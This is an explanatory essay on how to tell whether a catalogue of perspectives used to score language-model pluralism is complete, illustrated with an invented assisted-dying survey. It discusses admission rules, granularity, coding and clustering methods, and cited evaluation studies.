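# How to Know When a Catalogue of Perspectives on a Contested Question Is Complete

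## What a catalogue of perspectives is and why evaluators need one

A catalogue of perspectives is a list of the distinct positions people take on a contested question, together with the reasons that set each position apart. Social scientists draw up such lists when they analyse interviews. Evaluators of language models now use them as marking schemes, counting how many of the listed perspectives a model's answer represents. The mark depends on which perspectives are listed, and the list itself doesn't show which ones are missing. Anyone who wants to rely on the mark therefore needs another way to find out how much the catalogue leaves out.

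One invented example runs through everything that follows. Researchers ask 60 people, "Should assisted dying be legal?", and sort the replies into nine perspectives:

1. Legal for any competent adult, because a person's life is their own.
2. Legal for the terminally ill only, because medicine cannot relieve all suffering at the end.
3. Legal for lasting, unbearable illness too, because years of suffering matter as much as weeks.
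4. Legal, but without doctors, because a healer should not also end lives.
5. Legal, because it already happens in secret and open rules would make it safer.
6. Illegal, because taking a life is always wrong.
7. Illegal, because old, ill and disabled people would come under pressure to die.
8. Illegal until everyone can get good palliative care, because without it the choice is not free.
9. Illegal, but with no punishment for relatives who help out of compassion.

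Suppose a language model answers the same question in four paragraphs, and two judges have to say whether the answer represented all the views. The first judge has "for" and "against" in mind, finds both, and says yes. The second works in a hospice, sees nothing about access to palliative care, and says no. Both have read the answer carefully, but they disagree about which views "all" includes. More careful reading will not settle that, so someone has to write down a list of the views.

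Published promises of balance have the same problem. OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for how its assistant should behave, refers to "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*). Outsiders cannot check whether an answer about assisted dying meets this standard until someone says which viewpoints on the subject are significant.

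Evaluators have tried to work without a catalogue. They can compare two answers and judge which is more pluralistic, but as Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, such comparisons capture relative differences and do not estimate the range of views itself. The better answer may still omit half of what people think. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares model outputs with individual human responses, which removes the need for predefined categories. This method still depends on a human reference, as a catalogue does, because it misses any view that none of the respondents wrote down.

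### The aim behind the score

These tests serve an aim called Overton pluralism, which *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines. An answer is correct if people can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority across various backgrounds would agree with it. A reasonable answer needs only suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or the agreement of "significant swaths of the population". The set of all reasonable answers to a question is its Overton window, a term borrowed from political science, where it means the range of policy ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its output contains the whole window, either as a set of answers or as one response that brings them together.

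The same paper sets out two other aims that often go under the word "pluralism". A model is steerably pluralistic if it faithfully reflects whichever perspective or group it is told to reflect, for instance when a user asks how a Catholic hospice chaplain would see assisted dying. It is distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a stated population does, so that a position with 20% support turns up in about 20% of its replies. Neither aim requires one answer to hold every view, and so neither leans on a catalogue in quite the way that Overton pluralism does. (A distributional test needs to know how many people hold each view, which is a heavier demand.)

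The definition depends on the word "reasonable" but leaves it loose. Its two criteria are joined by "or", so a position that hardly anyone holds could enter the window on suggestive evidence alone, and a popular position could enter with no evidence at all. The definition also gives no number for "significant swaths". Sorensen and colleagues allow further restrictions imposed from above, such as safety rules. They concede that defining the window may be difficult, and warn that a badly defined one can produce false balance, where a model gives a fringe position the same standing as a well-supported one. Their two proposed measurements face the same difficulty, because both require someone to write a list of answers for each question. One lists the answers in the window and checks which of them a response contains, while the other lists the *unreasonable* answers and checks that a response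 avoids them.

There is still little research on this aim. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) surveyed work available up to mid-October 2026 and sorted 29 eligible papers by the kind of pluralism studied and the people used as a reference. Some papers went into more than one class, and four of the 38 resulting assignments concerned Overton pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani caution that these counts describe their search, not the whole field.

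### Coverage score and validity

The survey also gives the arithmetic in its simplest form. Let C be the set of perspectives in the catalogue and A the set of perspectives in the model's answer. Write |C| for the number of items in C, and A ∩ C for the perspectives that appear in both. Then:

coverage score = |A ∩ C| / |C|

validity = |A ∩ C| / |A|

The coverage score is the share of the catalogue's perspectives that the answer represents, and validity is the share of the answer's perspectives that the catalogue contains. These are the information retrieval measures recall and precision, which Sorensen and colleagues suggested for this purpose.

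Suppose the model's answer on assisted dying makes seven points. Two of them, "patients should control their own deaths" and "the choice belongs to the individual", express the same perspective, so the evaluator merges them and counts six. Five of the six match entries in the nine-entry catalogue: the right of any competent adult, the case for the terminally ill, the wrongness of taking life, the risk of pressure, and a ban that spares relatives who help out of compassion. The sixth, that each region should decide by referendum, matches nothing. The coverage score is therefore 5/9, or 0.56, and validity is 5/6, or 0.83. If the evaluator forgot to merge the paraphrases, the coverage score would rise to 6/9, or 0.67, even though the answer covers no additional perspective.

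Coverage on its own is easy to inflate. A second model might list 25 different positions, including all nine in the catalogue, and score a perfect 1.0 for coverage. Its validity would be 9/25, or 0.36. Wu and Bodhwani want the two figures considered together because a system can look more pluralistic simply by generating more views, including views that nobody supports.

Both formulas require a rule for deciding when a passage in an answer matches an entry in the catalogue. People phrase the same view differently, so the rule has to compare meaning. The formulas also require the entries to be the same kind of item. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026), for example, breaks crowd responses into non-overlapping claims and tests whether a model covers them. One perspective in the assisted-dying list could yield several such claims, so counting claims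 and counting perspectives could give different denominators for the same 60 replies.

The largest assumption is that C is the right set. For example, the referendum view counted against the model. The model may have made it up, or thousands of people may hold it and the researchers did not happen to ask any of them. The validity figure is the same in both cases. Wu and Bodhwani make the general point that a benchmark can test a model only on views that could have surfaced when its makers gathered their material.

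The completeness of the catalogue also matters, and it doesn't depend on any model. Completeness is the share of perspectives qualifying under the catalogue's stated rules that the catalogue includes. If twelve perspectives on assisted dying qualify and the researchers have found nine, completeness is 9/12, or 0.75. The researchers can't calculate this figure at that point, because they know how many perspectives they have found but not how many there are in total.

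### Where the idea of saturation came from

Interview researchers faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. They usually stop at saturation, the point at which further data bring little or nothing new. They usually judge what is new by counting codes, the labels a researcher gives to ideas found in an interview or a text. "Fear of pressure on the old" could be a code in the assisted-dying study. Saturation was first used to answer a different question, so a lack of new codes may not show that a catalogue of perspectives is complete.

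The idea comes from grounded theory, a way of building sociological theories from field notes and interviews that Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in their 1967 book, *The Discovery of Grounded Theory*. One chapter had already appeared as an article, *The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis* (Glaser, 1965). Its running example is a study of how nurses respond to dying patients. The analyst compares each incident with earlier ones in the same category, here the "social loss" that a nurse sees in a patient's death, to work out the category's properties. Age turned out to be the baseline from which nurses judged the loss. Once that was clear, further incidents in which a nurse mentioned a patient's age added nothing to the theory, so the analyst could stop coding them. The analyst still coded and compared cases that broke the pattern, such as when nurses saw the death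 of an 85-year-old woman as a great loss because of her "wonderful personality".

In Glaser's method, saturation applies to a category within a theory. Glaser lets the analyst shorten the original list of categories as the theory grows, merge several under one higher concept, and leave earlier pages uncoded when a new category turns up late and then saturates, because whatever the analyst missed will probably change the theory little. This is sound advice for a theorist but not for someone compiling a catalogue. Suppose a theory holds that people's attitudes to assisted dying follow from how far they trust doctors. A respondent who wants assisted dying legal but without doctors fits the theory as a case of low trust. The analyst could leave that view unlabelled without weakening the theory, but the catalogue would then be missing one of its nine entries. Glaser also says that the method does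 not aim to guarantee that two analysts working separately on the same data will reach the same results, a guarantee that a marking scheme can hardly do without.

Later researchers changed the meaning of "saturation". Guest, Namey and Chen (2020) trace the shift in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*. For Glaser and Strauss, saturation was the point at which a theoretical model stabilised. Many researchers who analyse interviews are not building a theory of that kind, and among them the broader term "data saturation" spread, meaning the point at which new data produce little or no new information on the research question. In *Saturation in qualitative research*, Saunders, Sim and colleagues (2017) count four meanings in use. Besides the original one, some authors mean that no new codes or themes are appearing, some that the data contain enough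 examples of themes chosen in advance, and some that interviewees have begun to repeat what earlier ones said. The literature review in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* records that others treat several of these as one concept. A report that "saturation was reached" therefore tells readers very little unless it specifies which kind.

The closest of these to what a catalogue needs is the absence of new codes, but that describes only the interviews already done. Guest and colleagues cite simulations by van Rijnsoever that use a broader definition, under which saturation is reached when every code in the population has appeared at least once in the sample. The compiler of a catalogue would like to know when this has happened. Van Rijnsoever could tell because the populations were hypothetical and their codes were known from the start. The researchers with their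 60 replies have no such list of codes to check against.

### Three things that "complete" can mean

If the researchers nevertheless say that their catalogue of views on assisted dying is complete, they could be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Researchers who call a catalogue complete may mean that it names every kind of view. This claim is about the number of entries, so a view held by one person in ten thousand counts as much as one held by half the country, provided the catalogue's rules admit it. A run of interviews that turns up no new views gives this claim some support, but much less if the interviewees all resemble each other. Glaser and Strauss told researchers to seek out groups that would stretch the diversity of the data. To justify the claim, researchers need varied sources, a deliberate search for people likely to disagree with everything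 found so far, and an estimate of how many kinds of view remain unseen.

Or they may mean that every view is understood. The seventh entry in the list, the risk of pressure, names a view but barely explains it. Pressure might come from relatives who want an inheritance, from hospitals short of beds, or from patients' own sense that they are a burden. An interview with an independent official might catch pressure from relatives, but it would do little about a patient's sense of being a burden. If a model's answer mentions "concerns about abuse, which safeguards can address", a grader with only the short label will probably mark the view as covered, even though someone who fears the sense of being a burden will not recognise their own view in the answer. Adding more entries to the list cannot fix this. Evidence that a view is understood has to come from asking several people who hold it about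 their reasons and exceptions, and whether the written entry is fair. Saunders and colleagues describe a similar distinction, drawn by Hennink and colleagues, between code saturation, when new data stop yielding new codes, and meaning saturation, when the researcher fully understands the codes already found.

The remaining claim is that the catalogue includes nearly everyone's view. This claim counts people rather than perspectives, so rare views hardly matter. In the earlier example, the catalogue had nine of the twelve perspectives that exist. If 1.5% of the population holds the three missing ones, the catalogue contains the views of 98.5% of people. If the interviewers never reached a religious community in which those three views are common, the missing share might be 20%. Completeness is 0.75 in both cases. Poole-Dayan and colleagues show the same difference when scoring an answer. They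 found six viewpoints on gun control, and an answer that reflected only two of them would score 0.33 if viewpoints are counted but about 0.66 if people are counted, because about 61% of participants supported one of the two. Claims about people require a named population and a sample whose relation to it is known. Sixty volunteers from a hospice charity's mailing list might supply a rich set of views, but they could not show what share of the public holds any of them.

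The score determines which of these claims an evaluator needs. The plain coverage score gives every entry equal weight, so it depends on the first claim, and a missing view distorts it even if few people hold that view. A score weighted by prevalence changes little when rare views are missing, but it requires accurate prevalence figures for the common ones. Both scores require entries that a grader can recognise in somebody else's words.

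## Deciding whose views belong in the catalogue

The completeness figure of 9/12 in the assisted-dying example assumes that twelve perspectives qualified, a total that did not come from the interviews. The total depends on whose views count, at what date, and by what rule a position is included, all of which the compiler has to decide. Changing any of them may change the total, so a completeness figure is meaningless unless they are stated with it.

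### Population, date and wording

Support for assisted dying depends on who is surveyed. The systematic review *Voluntary-assisted dying, euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide* covered 521 studies from 1936 to 2023, with almost two million individual responses. Support varied widely, and doctors were on average less supportive than the general public. Doctors also differ by country. In *Physicians' preferences for their own end of life*, Mroz and colleagues (2025) asked doctors to imagine having advanced cancer. The share who considered euthanasia a good or very good option for themselves ranged from 37.9% in Italy to 80.8% in Belgium. These figures measure doctors' wishes for their own deaths, not their opinions about the law, but differences this large suggest that a rule admitting views by how many people hold them could easily produce different catalogues in the two countries.

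The population can be a set of specific groups rather than the general public. Newman (2005), in *Links Between Ethics and Public Policy*, studied the moral and political positions of 41 people: health and legal professionals, clergy, social workers, caregivers, ethicists, and people who were old or infirm. Newman regarded these groups as the main decision-makers at the end of life. That choice is defensible, but it leaves out the typical healthy thirty-year-old voter. A catalogue built from this population could be complete for those groups and still miss many of the views voters hold.

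Evaluators of language models have mostly chosen the broadest population. All four Overton-pluralism entries in Wu and Bodhwani's survey used an aggregate population, which the researchers did not divide by country or social group. Wu and Bodhwani suggest that the reference set could instead vary by group, so that hospice nurses, for example, would have their own list. However, dividing the population more finely leaves fewer respondents from which to build each list.

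The date of a catalogue matters because some views depend on circumstances. The eighth view in the example holds that assisted dying should stay illegal until everyone can get good palliative care. If everyone could get it next year, people who hold that view would have to drop their objection or find another. The law may also change opinion. Mroz and colleagues found that where both euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide were legal, the odds that a doctor would favour euthanasia in the cancer scenario were about three times as high. A comparison between places cannot show whether the law shaped the opinions or the reverse, but it is a good reason not to reuse an old list after the law changes.

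The wording of the question can also exclude people before anyone has answered. Mroz and colleagues use "assisted dying" to mean that a doctor either gives a patient a lethal drug at the patient's request or supplies the drug for the patient to take. Under that definition, the fourth view, "legal, but without doctors", isn't a position on assisted dying, because both practices involve a doctor. A compiler who borrowed the definition would leave that view out without deciding to.

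In the running example, the population is the adults living in one country, and the date is the year of the interviews. Any position qualifies if someone in that population holds it for a stated reason. Twelve perspectives qualify under these limits.

### The reasonableness rule and its two halves

Most compilers want something stricter than an open rule. Overton pluralism includes a stricter test, from Sorensen and colleagues, which accepts an answer if it has either suggestive evidence or significant agreement behind it. The two criteria measure different things, and each is difficult to apply to a question like assisted dying.

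Evidence bears on the factual part of a perspective. The seventh view predicts that old, ill and disabled people would come under pressure to die, and researchers could look for such pressure in places that have changed the law. It is hard to imagine a survey or a trial that would count as suggestive evidence for the sixth view, that taking a life is always wrong. The definition does not say that philosophical argument counts as evidence. If it does not count, a purely moral view can enter the catalogue only by being popular, however carefully its supporters argue for it.

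Agreement is easier to measure, once someone has supplied the missing number and named a population, but it also requires the right survey question. Pollsters usually ask whether assisted dying should be legal, but a perspective also includes the reasons for the answer. If 60% of people say yes, that figure combines supporters of at least five of the nine views, and the compiler can't tell from it how many people hold any one of them.

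Two invented cases show how a view can meet only one half of the test. Suppose 15% of adults hold the fifth view, that assisted dying already happens in secret and open rules would make it safer, but a careful study using anonymous interviews with doctors finds almost no secret cases. Now suppose only 2% want assisted dying to be legal but without doctors, while several well-run studies find that patients confide less in doctors who may also help them die. Both views belong in the catalogue because "or" joins the two halves. A compiler who relied only on polls would leave out the rare view, one who relied only on evidence would leave out the popular view, and one who replaced "or" with "and" would leave out both.

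The rule also treats verified and refuted answers differently. An answer that someone can conclusively verify moves from the category of reasonable answers to that of correct ones. The rule has no matching provision for an answer that someone has conclusively refuted, so a popular error could stay in the window unless the compiler uses the separate power to add top-down restrictions. To remedy false balance, Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a model might state how much support or certainty each answer has. That would help readers, but the coverage score would still count the popular error as one full entry.

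In practice, methods for finding the window tend to leave out the evidence half of the definition. Sorensen and colleagues propose surveying a population, clustering the responses, and then filtering them by a second poll with a minimum level of support, or by some other top-down rule. Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote the two-part definition but build their list from clusters of U.S. survey participants, without weighing evidence at any step. Their list would omit a position that was well supported by evidence but held by none of those participants, even though the definition includes it.

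### Counting people, experts or publications

A minimum prevalence, or floor, puts a number on the agreement half by admitting every perspective that at least, say, 5% of the population holds. Anyone with the survey data can check whether a perspective qualifies. A floor includes badly argued views if enough people hold them and excludes rare ones whatever their merits. It can also raise a catalogue's measured completeness without any new interviews. Suppose, in the example, that 2% of adults hold the fourth view, 3% hold the ninth, and more than 5% hold each of the other seven, while the three undiscovered views total 1.5%. Only seven perspectives qualify under a 5% floor, and the researchers have found all seven, so completeness rises from 0.75 to 1.0.

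Another problem with the 5% floor is that a view with 5.1% support counts in full while one with 4.9% does not count at all. The prevalence-weighted score of Poole-Dayan and colleagues avoids this because a rare view stays on the list but changes the score only slightly.

Experts could decide instead. The catalogue might admit any position that a qualified specialist has defended in print, which would include rare but well-argued views and exclude popular ones that no specialist has defended. Sorensen and colleagues note that this kind of expert judgement is difficult to scale. Researchers have had a related argument in Q methodology, which studies viewpoints by having participants rank statements about a topic. In *From Concourse to Q Sample to Testing Theory*, Brown, Baltrinic and Jencius (2019) criticise a study that had subject experts vote on which statements were important enough to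 include, and call the resulting set "of doubtful representativeness". A catalogue could have the same problem, since the positions that experts think important may all come from a narrow range of opinion. On moral questions it isn't even clear who the experts are, since a palliative care doctor's knowledge of pain gives the doctor no special authority on whether a person's life is their own.

Under Wikipedia's rule of due weight, editors give each viewpoint space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources. The views of tiny minorities normally get none, even if somebody could prove them right. The number of ordinary people who hold a view does not matter, so a common belief stays out if it is absent from serious publications, but a view that a few prominent authors support may get in.

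That rule was once broader. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, recalls that his last draft of the neutrality policy, from January 2002, required editors to "fairly represent all sides of a dispute". The current policy limits this to "all the significant views that have been published by reliable sources". A compiler following the first version would write a different list from one following the second. The promise of balance in OpenAI's Model Spec is close to the later wording.

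### Discourses and the concourse

Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008), in *Discursive Representation*, argue that democratic forums should represent discourses as well as people. A discourse is a shared set of concepts and assumptions through which people make sense of an issue, including who can act, what motivates them, and how they relate to one another. On crime, for example, one discourse stresses the psychopathology of criminals and points to retribution, while another treats crime as a rational choice and points to deterrence. Dryzek and Niemeyer want every relevant discourse represented, however few people subscribe to it, so that proposals face criticism from every direction. They even see a possible use for a standpoint that nobody holds, like that of the devil's advocate who used to argue against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church.

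This rule protects marginal views better than any floor can. It also suits cases where nobody can say who the population is. Dryzek and Niemeyer have international bodies in mind, but a chatbot with users in a hundred countries raises much the same problem. A compiler who borrows the rule faces two difficulties. First, Dryzek and Niemeyer distinguish discourses from opinions on particular issues. People who share a discourse about medicine and compassion could still disagree about the law, and a list of discourses might leave that disagreement out. Second, the rule admits "relevant" discourses, which is as hard to apply without a definition as "reasonable" is, and Dryzek and Niemeyer tie relevance to the issue at hand without giving any further test.

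They recommend Q methodology, among other methods, for finding the discourses. Participants rank 35 to 60 statements from "most agree" to "most disagree", and a statistical technique called factor analysis then groups people with similar rankings. A study of Russian politics in the late 1990s found three discourses this way, including one whose adherents rejected both the Soviet Union and what followed it and hoped for prosperity under a disciplined autocracy. Researchers commonly recruit participants for variety, not at random, so, as *Views on deceased organ donation in the Netherlands* explains, the method can explore which viewpoints exist but not what proportion of the population holds each. A compiler can therefore use it to apply a discourse rule but not a prevalence floor.

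Q researchers draw their statements from the concourse, which is everything people say about a topic in ordinary conversation and commentary. As a rule for admitting views, it excludes nothing that anyone says. But Brown and colleagues describe concourses as infinite in principle, so researchers collect a sample and cannot calculate what share of the whole it covers. In Brown and colleagues' case study, 48 graduates of a programme for teachers wrote more than 45,000 words of feedback, from which the researchers extracted 562 statements and then chose 50 for ranking.

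A catalogue may escape this problem because it lists perspectives rather than statements, and people can express one perspective in endless ways. William Stephenson proposed in *Protoconcursus* that language could be reduced to "a relatively small number of schemata", or underlying patterns. If he was right, an endless concourse of statements might contain a limited number of views. But this is an assumption, and the compiler still sees only the stand-in for the concourse.

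Researchers can introduce bias while gathering that stand-in. Stephenson noticed that the psychologist Carl Jung had written many more statements describing introverts than extroverts, so a random selection of them would have reproduced the imbalance. His remedy was to sort the statements into categories and draw equally from each. This balances the statements researchers have gathered but doesn't add any they missed. *A literature review to guide novice researchers using Q methodology* (Kenward, 2019) located 44 papers and reported that few Q studies give much detail about how researchers assembled the concourse, so readers often cannot check the gathering.

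Something like a concourse rule is already used to test language models. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* takes its reference claims from natural crowd responses. This method includes claims that a survey designer might not think to ask about, but it leaves out views that people hold and do not post.

### Two rules applied to assisted dying

The choice of rule can change which model wins. Of the nine views that the researchers found, the 5% floor removes the fourth (legal, but without doctors) and the ninth (illegal, but with no punishment for relatives), leaving seven. The expert rule admits any position that a specialist in ethics, law or medicine has defended in print. If a search finds such a defence for every view except the fifth, because specialists in this invented country have read the study that found almost no secret cases, the expert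 rule leaves eight. Only six views appear on both lists.

We can now score two answers. The first, from the earlier example, matched views 1, 2, 6, 7 and 9. The second, from another model, matches views 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7.

| Rule of admission | Entries in the catalogue | Coverage of first answer | Coverage of second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open rule | 9 | 5/9 = 0.56 | 5/9 = 0.56 |
| 5% floor | 7 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
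| Published expert defence | 8 | 5/8 = 0.63 | 4/8 = 0.50 |

The same two answers tie under the open rule, but the second wins under the floor and the first wins under the expert rule.

### The objection that whoever draws the boundary decides the result

A critic could argue from that table that the score measures the compiler's choices as much as the model's. A developer whose model tends to repeat popular opinion would prefer the floor, while one whose model has absorbed a lot of academic ethics would prefer the expert rule. Even an honest compiler may affect the score by finding some views more serious than others. Dryzek and Niemeyer similarly worry that their own proposal could give power to "an unaccountable social scientific elite". Wu and Bodhwani call the reference set "socially situated" because it depends on who proposed the viewpoints, who judged them defensible, and what happened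 when the judges disagreed.

The usual reply is that compilers can publish the rejected views, the reason for each rejection and the models' answers with the catalogue, so that anyone who dislikes the rule can apply another and recompute the scores.

This reply works well for the example. Someone who objects to the 5% floor can restore the fourth and ninth views, check both answers against them, and see that the second model's lead disappears. Critics can then debate whether a view with 2% support belongs on the list, knowing how many points the decision changes. Sometimes it will matter little. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues moved from equal weights to prevalence weights, the average score across models rose from 0.39 to 0.48, but the broad pattern held, with Gemma 3-27B significantly below average on both measures. Changing the weights is milder than removing entries, however, so this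 result does not show that rankings would hold under a different admission rule.

However, recomputing can only restore views that somebody collected. Nobody collected the three undiscovered views on assisted dying, so they are not on the list of exclusions. If the researchers had interviewed only hospital staff, no later change of rule would produce the views of people who avoid hospitals. Changing the population or the date therefore usually means going back to ask more people. Some scoring methods make missing views even harder to add. Poole-Dayan and colleagues count a viewpoint as covered when the people who hold it give the model's answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. If nobody in the study holds a view, a critic can write it down afterwards but has no ratings to score it with.

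Some rules also need information that the original study never gathered. A critic who wants to set a minimum prevalence cannot apply it to a Q study, because the study does not show how common each view is. Compilers should therefore collect views under the widest practical rule, record who holds each view and what supports it, and filter the list afterwards, since adding views later takes new fieldwork.

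Even with a perfect archive, somebody has to choose the rule behind the single headline score that most readers will see. Compilers can at least choose it before they see any model's answers, so that they cannot pick a rule because it favours a particular model. Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest further checks on the people who draw up such lists: use statements from ordinary political language, ask the holders of a view whether the description fits them, have the researchers answer citizens' questions at a hearing, and invite public comment on the result. These checks would probably catch a boundary that looks absurd to outsiders, but they would not settle whether a view held by one adult in fifty belongs in the catalogue, because people who understand the choice can still disagree about it. When two defensible rules rank the models differently, compilers should report both rankings.

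## Deciding what counts as one perspective

Anyone can make a complete catalogue of views on assisted dying without doing any interviews. The list "for, against, conditional, undecided" covers everybody, including the people who hold the three views the researchers never found, so its completeness is 4/4. Any set of categories that covers every possible answer is complete in the same way, and adding "other" makes an incomplete list complete too. This works because the list leaves out people's reasons. A model could represent all four entries in two sentences without telling the reader why anyone disagrees.

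A completeness figure therefore means little unless the compiler also states how finely the catalogue divides positions into separate perspectives.

### The same views at three grains

Each of the nine entries in the invented example combines a stance with its main reason. The researchers could instead have sorted the replies by stance alone, or broken them into single claims.

| Grain | Example of an entry | Entries | Coverage of the first answer |
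|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | Conditional | 4 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Stance with main reason | Illegal, because taking a life is always wrong | 9 | 5/9 = 0.56 |
| Single claim | A healer should not also end lives | 17 | 8/17 = 0.47 |

The stance list puts views 1 and 5 under "for", views 6, 7 and 9 under "against", and views 2, 3, 4 and 8 under "conditional". The last group is odd because it combines people who would legalise assisted dying for the terminally ill now with people who would keep the ban until everyone can get palliative care. Dividing the views as finely as possible gives 19 claims, but only 17 are different, because three views include the claim "assisted dying should be illegal".

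The right-hand column shows the score for the model answer that matched views 1, 2, 6, 7 and 9, assuming that it states each of them in full. The same answer's score falls from 0.75 to 0.47 as the perspectives are divided more finely.

Listing individual claims instead of whole perspectives can also hide a missing view. Suppose someone thinks assisted dying should be illegal because a healer should not also end lives. Both claims are already among the 17, so this person would add nothing to a catalogue of claims. But their view matches none of the nine perspectives, because the only one that mentions healers includes the claim that assisted dying should be legal.

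*How Different, or Different How?* (Tarvirdians, Lorena and Oertel, 2026) describes each of 364 viewpoints on animal hunting from a debating website in two ways. The first is a single score from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly for). The second records whether the viewpoint is for, against or neutral on each of five concepts, such as "hunter" and "outdoor activity". This second method allows 3⁵ = 243 profiles, of which 35 occurred. So the same collection contains five positions or 35, depending on how finely the viewpoints are described. Two people who object to different things about hunting can get the same score on the five-point scale.

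The loss was visible when a dialogue system used each description to choose five viewpoints to show a user. With three stances on each of five concepts, there were 15 pairs of concept and stance to cover. Sessions that used the single score covered an average of 11.0 pairs, and sessions that used the profiles covered 13.7. However, the profiles still don't record reasons, and somebody had to choose the five concepts.

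### Coders with a codebook

Qualitative researchers usually divide their material by hand. One person codes some of the replies and writes a codebook, which gives each code a definition, an example and a note on what to exclude. A second coder applies the codebook to the same replies without seeing the first coder's labels. The two then discuss where their labels differ and rewrite any definition that confused them.

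High agreement between coders shows that the codebook is clear, but it doesn't show that the codes divide the views in the right places. Agreement also tends to be higher with coarser codes, because merging codes can never lower the percentage of replies on which coders agree. Suppose the two coders use nine codes and agree on 42 of the 60 replies, and on another 12 they agree about the stance but not the reason. If they merge the nine codes into the four stances, those 12 replies also count as agreements, and agreement rises from 70% to 90%.

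Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for chance. If *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement that chance alone would produce, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). This partly corrects for having fewer codes to choose from, but it still compares the coders only with each other, so two coders who overlook the same things can still get a high kappa.

A harder check is to give the second coder some replies without a codebook and ask how many views the replies contain. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) set a task of this kind for people and language models. They started with 762 opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, a website where users arrange short arguments for and against a claim. They then had GPT-4o expand each opinion into five versions of about 100 words, written in the style of related Reddit comments, which produced 3,810 arguments. Human raters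 gave a sample of 100 expansions an average of 4.92 out of 5 for fidelity to the original opinion.

For the counting task, Nie and colleagues joined several of these arguments into one passage, often with more than one version of the same opinion, and asked how many distinct opinions it contained. The best of 12 models answered correctly for 36.2% of passages, compared with 44.0% for people.

On the 47 passages that all 12 models got wrong, they counted too many opinions in 71.5% of their answers and too few in 24.6%. In one case, eight arguments about school and mental health came from only four opinions. Four of the arguments were versions of the complaint that schools force children to conform, and Nie and colleagues suggest that models count such differences in wording as different opinions. The percentages cover only the hardest passages, and the models, which include GPT-4o, are well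 behind today's. Still, a compiler who uses a model to divide the replies should check for duplicates first.

The correct answers in this test follow the boundaries that Kialo's users drew, which are one way of dividing the views. "Trophy hunting helps conservation efforts" and "trophy hunting benefits local communities" count as two opinions, though many people would give them as a single reason. The expansions can blur the boundaries too. One of the four passages about conformity also describes a girl who was bullied until she moved to online school, and bullying is the main point of a different opinion in the same set, so a reader could reasonably count it as an extra opinion.

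People did much better when they had a list of a topic's original opinions and were asked which one an expanded argument came from. They chose correctly 90.6% of the time. Counting is also harder for another reason, since the reader has to compare several arguments at once. But the gap is still a good reason not to treat a second coder's success with a finished codebook as evidence that the coder would have divided the replies the same way.

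### Grouping people by their votes

Another approach is to group people who vote alike, without labelling their reasons. On the consultation platform Polis, participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The software places them on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, then uses k-means to sort them into a given number of groups, each around a central point. Poole-Dayan and colleagues grouped their participants in a similar way.

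The number of groups depends heavily on the software. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 Polis conversations with large sets of votes. Polis can produce only two to five groups, so it could never find the nine views on assisted dying. Of the 114 conversations with a reported number, 85 had two groups. Polis also updates its groups as votes arrive, starting from the previous result each time, so the order of events can affect the outcome. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number stayed the same in 70 of 112 conversations, rose in 33 and fell in nine. Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are more accurate.

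Voting also reveals a reason only if a statement contains it. In the median conversation, the organiser wrote 23 statements before voting began. Participants can add their own, but the organiser may reject them. Suppose every statement about assisted dying concerned who should be eligible. Someone who believes taking a life is always wrong and someone who fears for disabled people would both vote "disagree" throughout. They would end up in the same group, and two of the nine views would be counted as one.

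### Grouping sentences by meaning

Software can also group the text itself. An embedding model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, and a clustering program then groups the sentences whose lists are similar. This is fast and needs no codebook, but it often groups sentences by subject rather than by perspective.

*Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested this by using embedding models to find arguments for or against a given claim. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which Nie and colleagues used to match Reddit comments to opinions, 39.7% of the arguments retrieved in one test were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Further training cut this to 2%, but on another set of arguments it raised the share that took the right side on the wrong topic from 5.6% to 12.9%. The tests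 involved searching rather than clustering, but both depend on the same distances between texts, so "Old people would come under pressure to die" and "safeguards would protect old people from pressure to die" could easily end up in one cluster.

Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, group whole texts as well as sentences. They took 1,500 human reviews of each of 100 books from the review site Goodreads. For each book, they used 1,000 reviews to form the clusters and held back 500 to compare with reviews written by models.

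Majer and colleagues first split the 1,000 reviews into sentences and clustered the sentences by meaning. Each cluster is an "aspect" of the discussion, such as disappointment with the ending. The program determined the number of aspects for each book and set aside sentences that fitted none. The researchers then counted how many of each review's sentences fell under each aspect, and clustered the reviews by these counts. They call these clusters of reviews "perspectives", and fixed their number at five per book.

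Five models wrote reviews of the same books under three conditions: with a plain instruction, with a setting that makes the wording more random, and with a different invented persona for each review. Coverage is the share of the human clusters that appeared at least once among a model's reviews. With personas, the results were:

| Model | Aspects covered | Perspectives covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 98% | 34% |
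| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 38% |
| OLMo2 1B | 76% | 40% |
| OLMo2 7B | 69% | 44% |
| GPT 4.1 | 66% | 50% |

Gemini 2.5 covered 98.0% of aspects, the highest figure in the study, but only 33.8% of perspectives. OLMo2 1B, with the more random setting, had the best perspective coverage of any model under any condition, at 51.6%. The held-back human reviews covered 97.6%, so the perspectives were common enough to turn up in a new sample.

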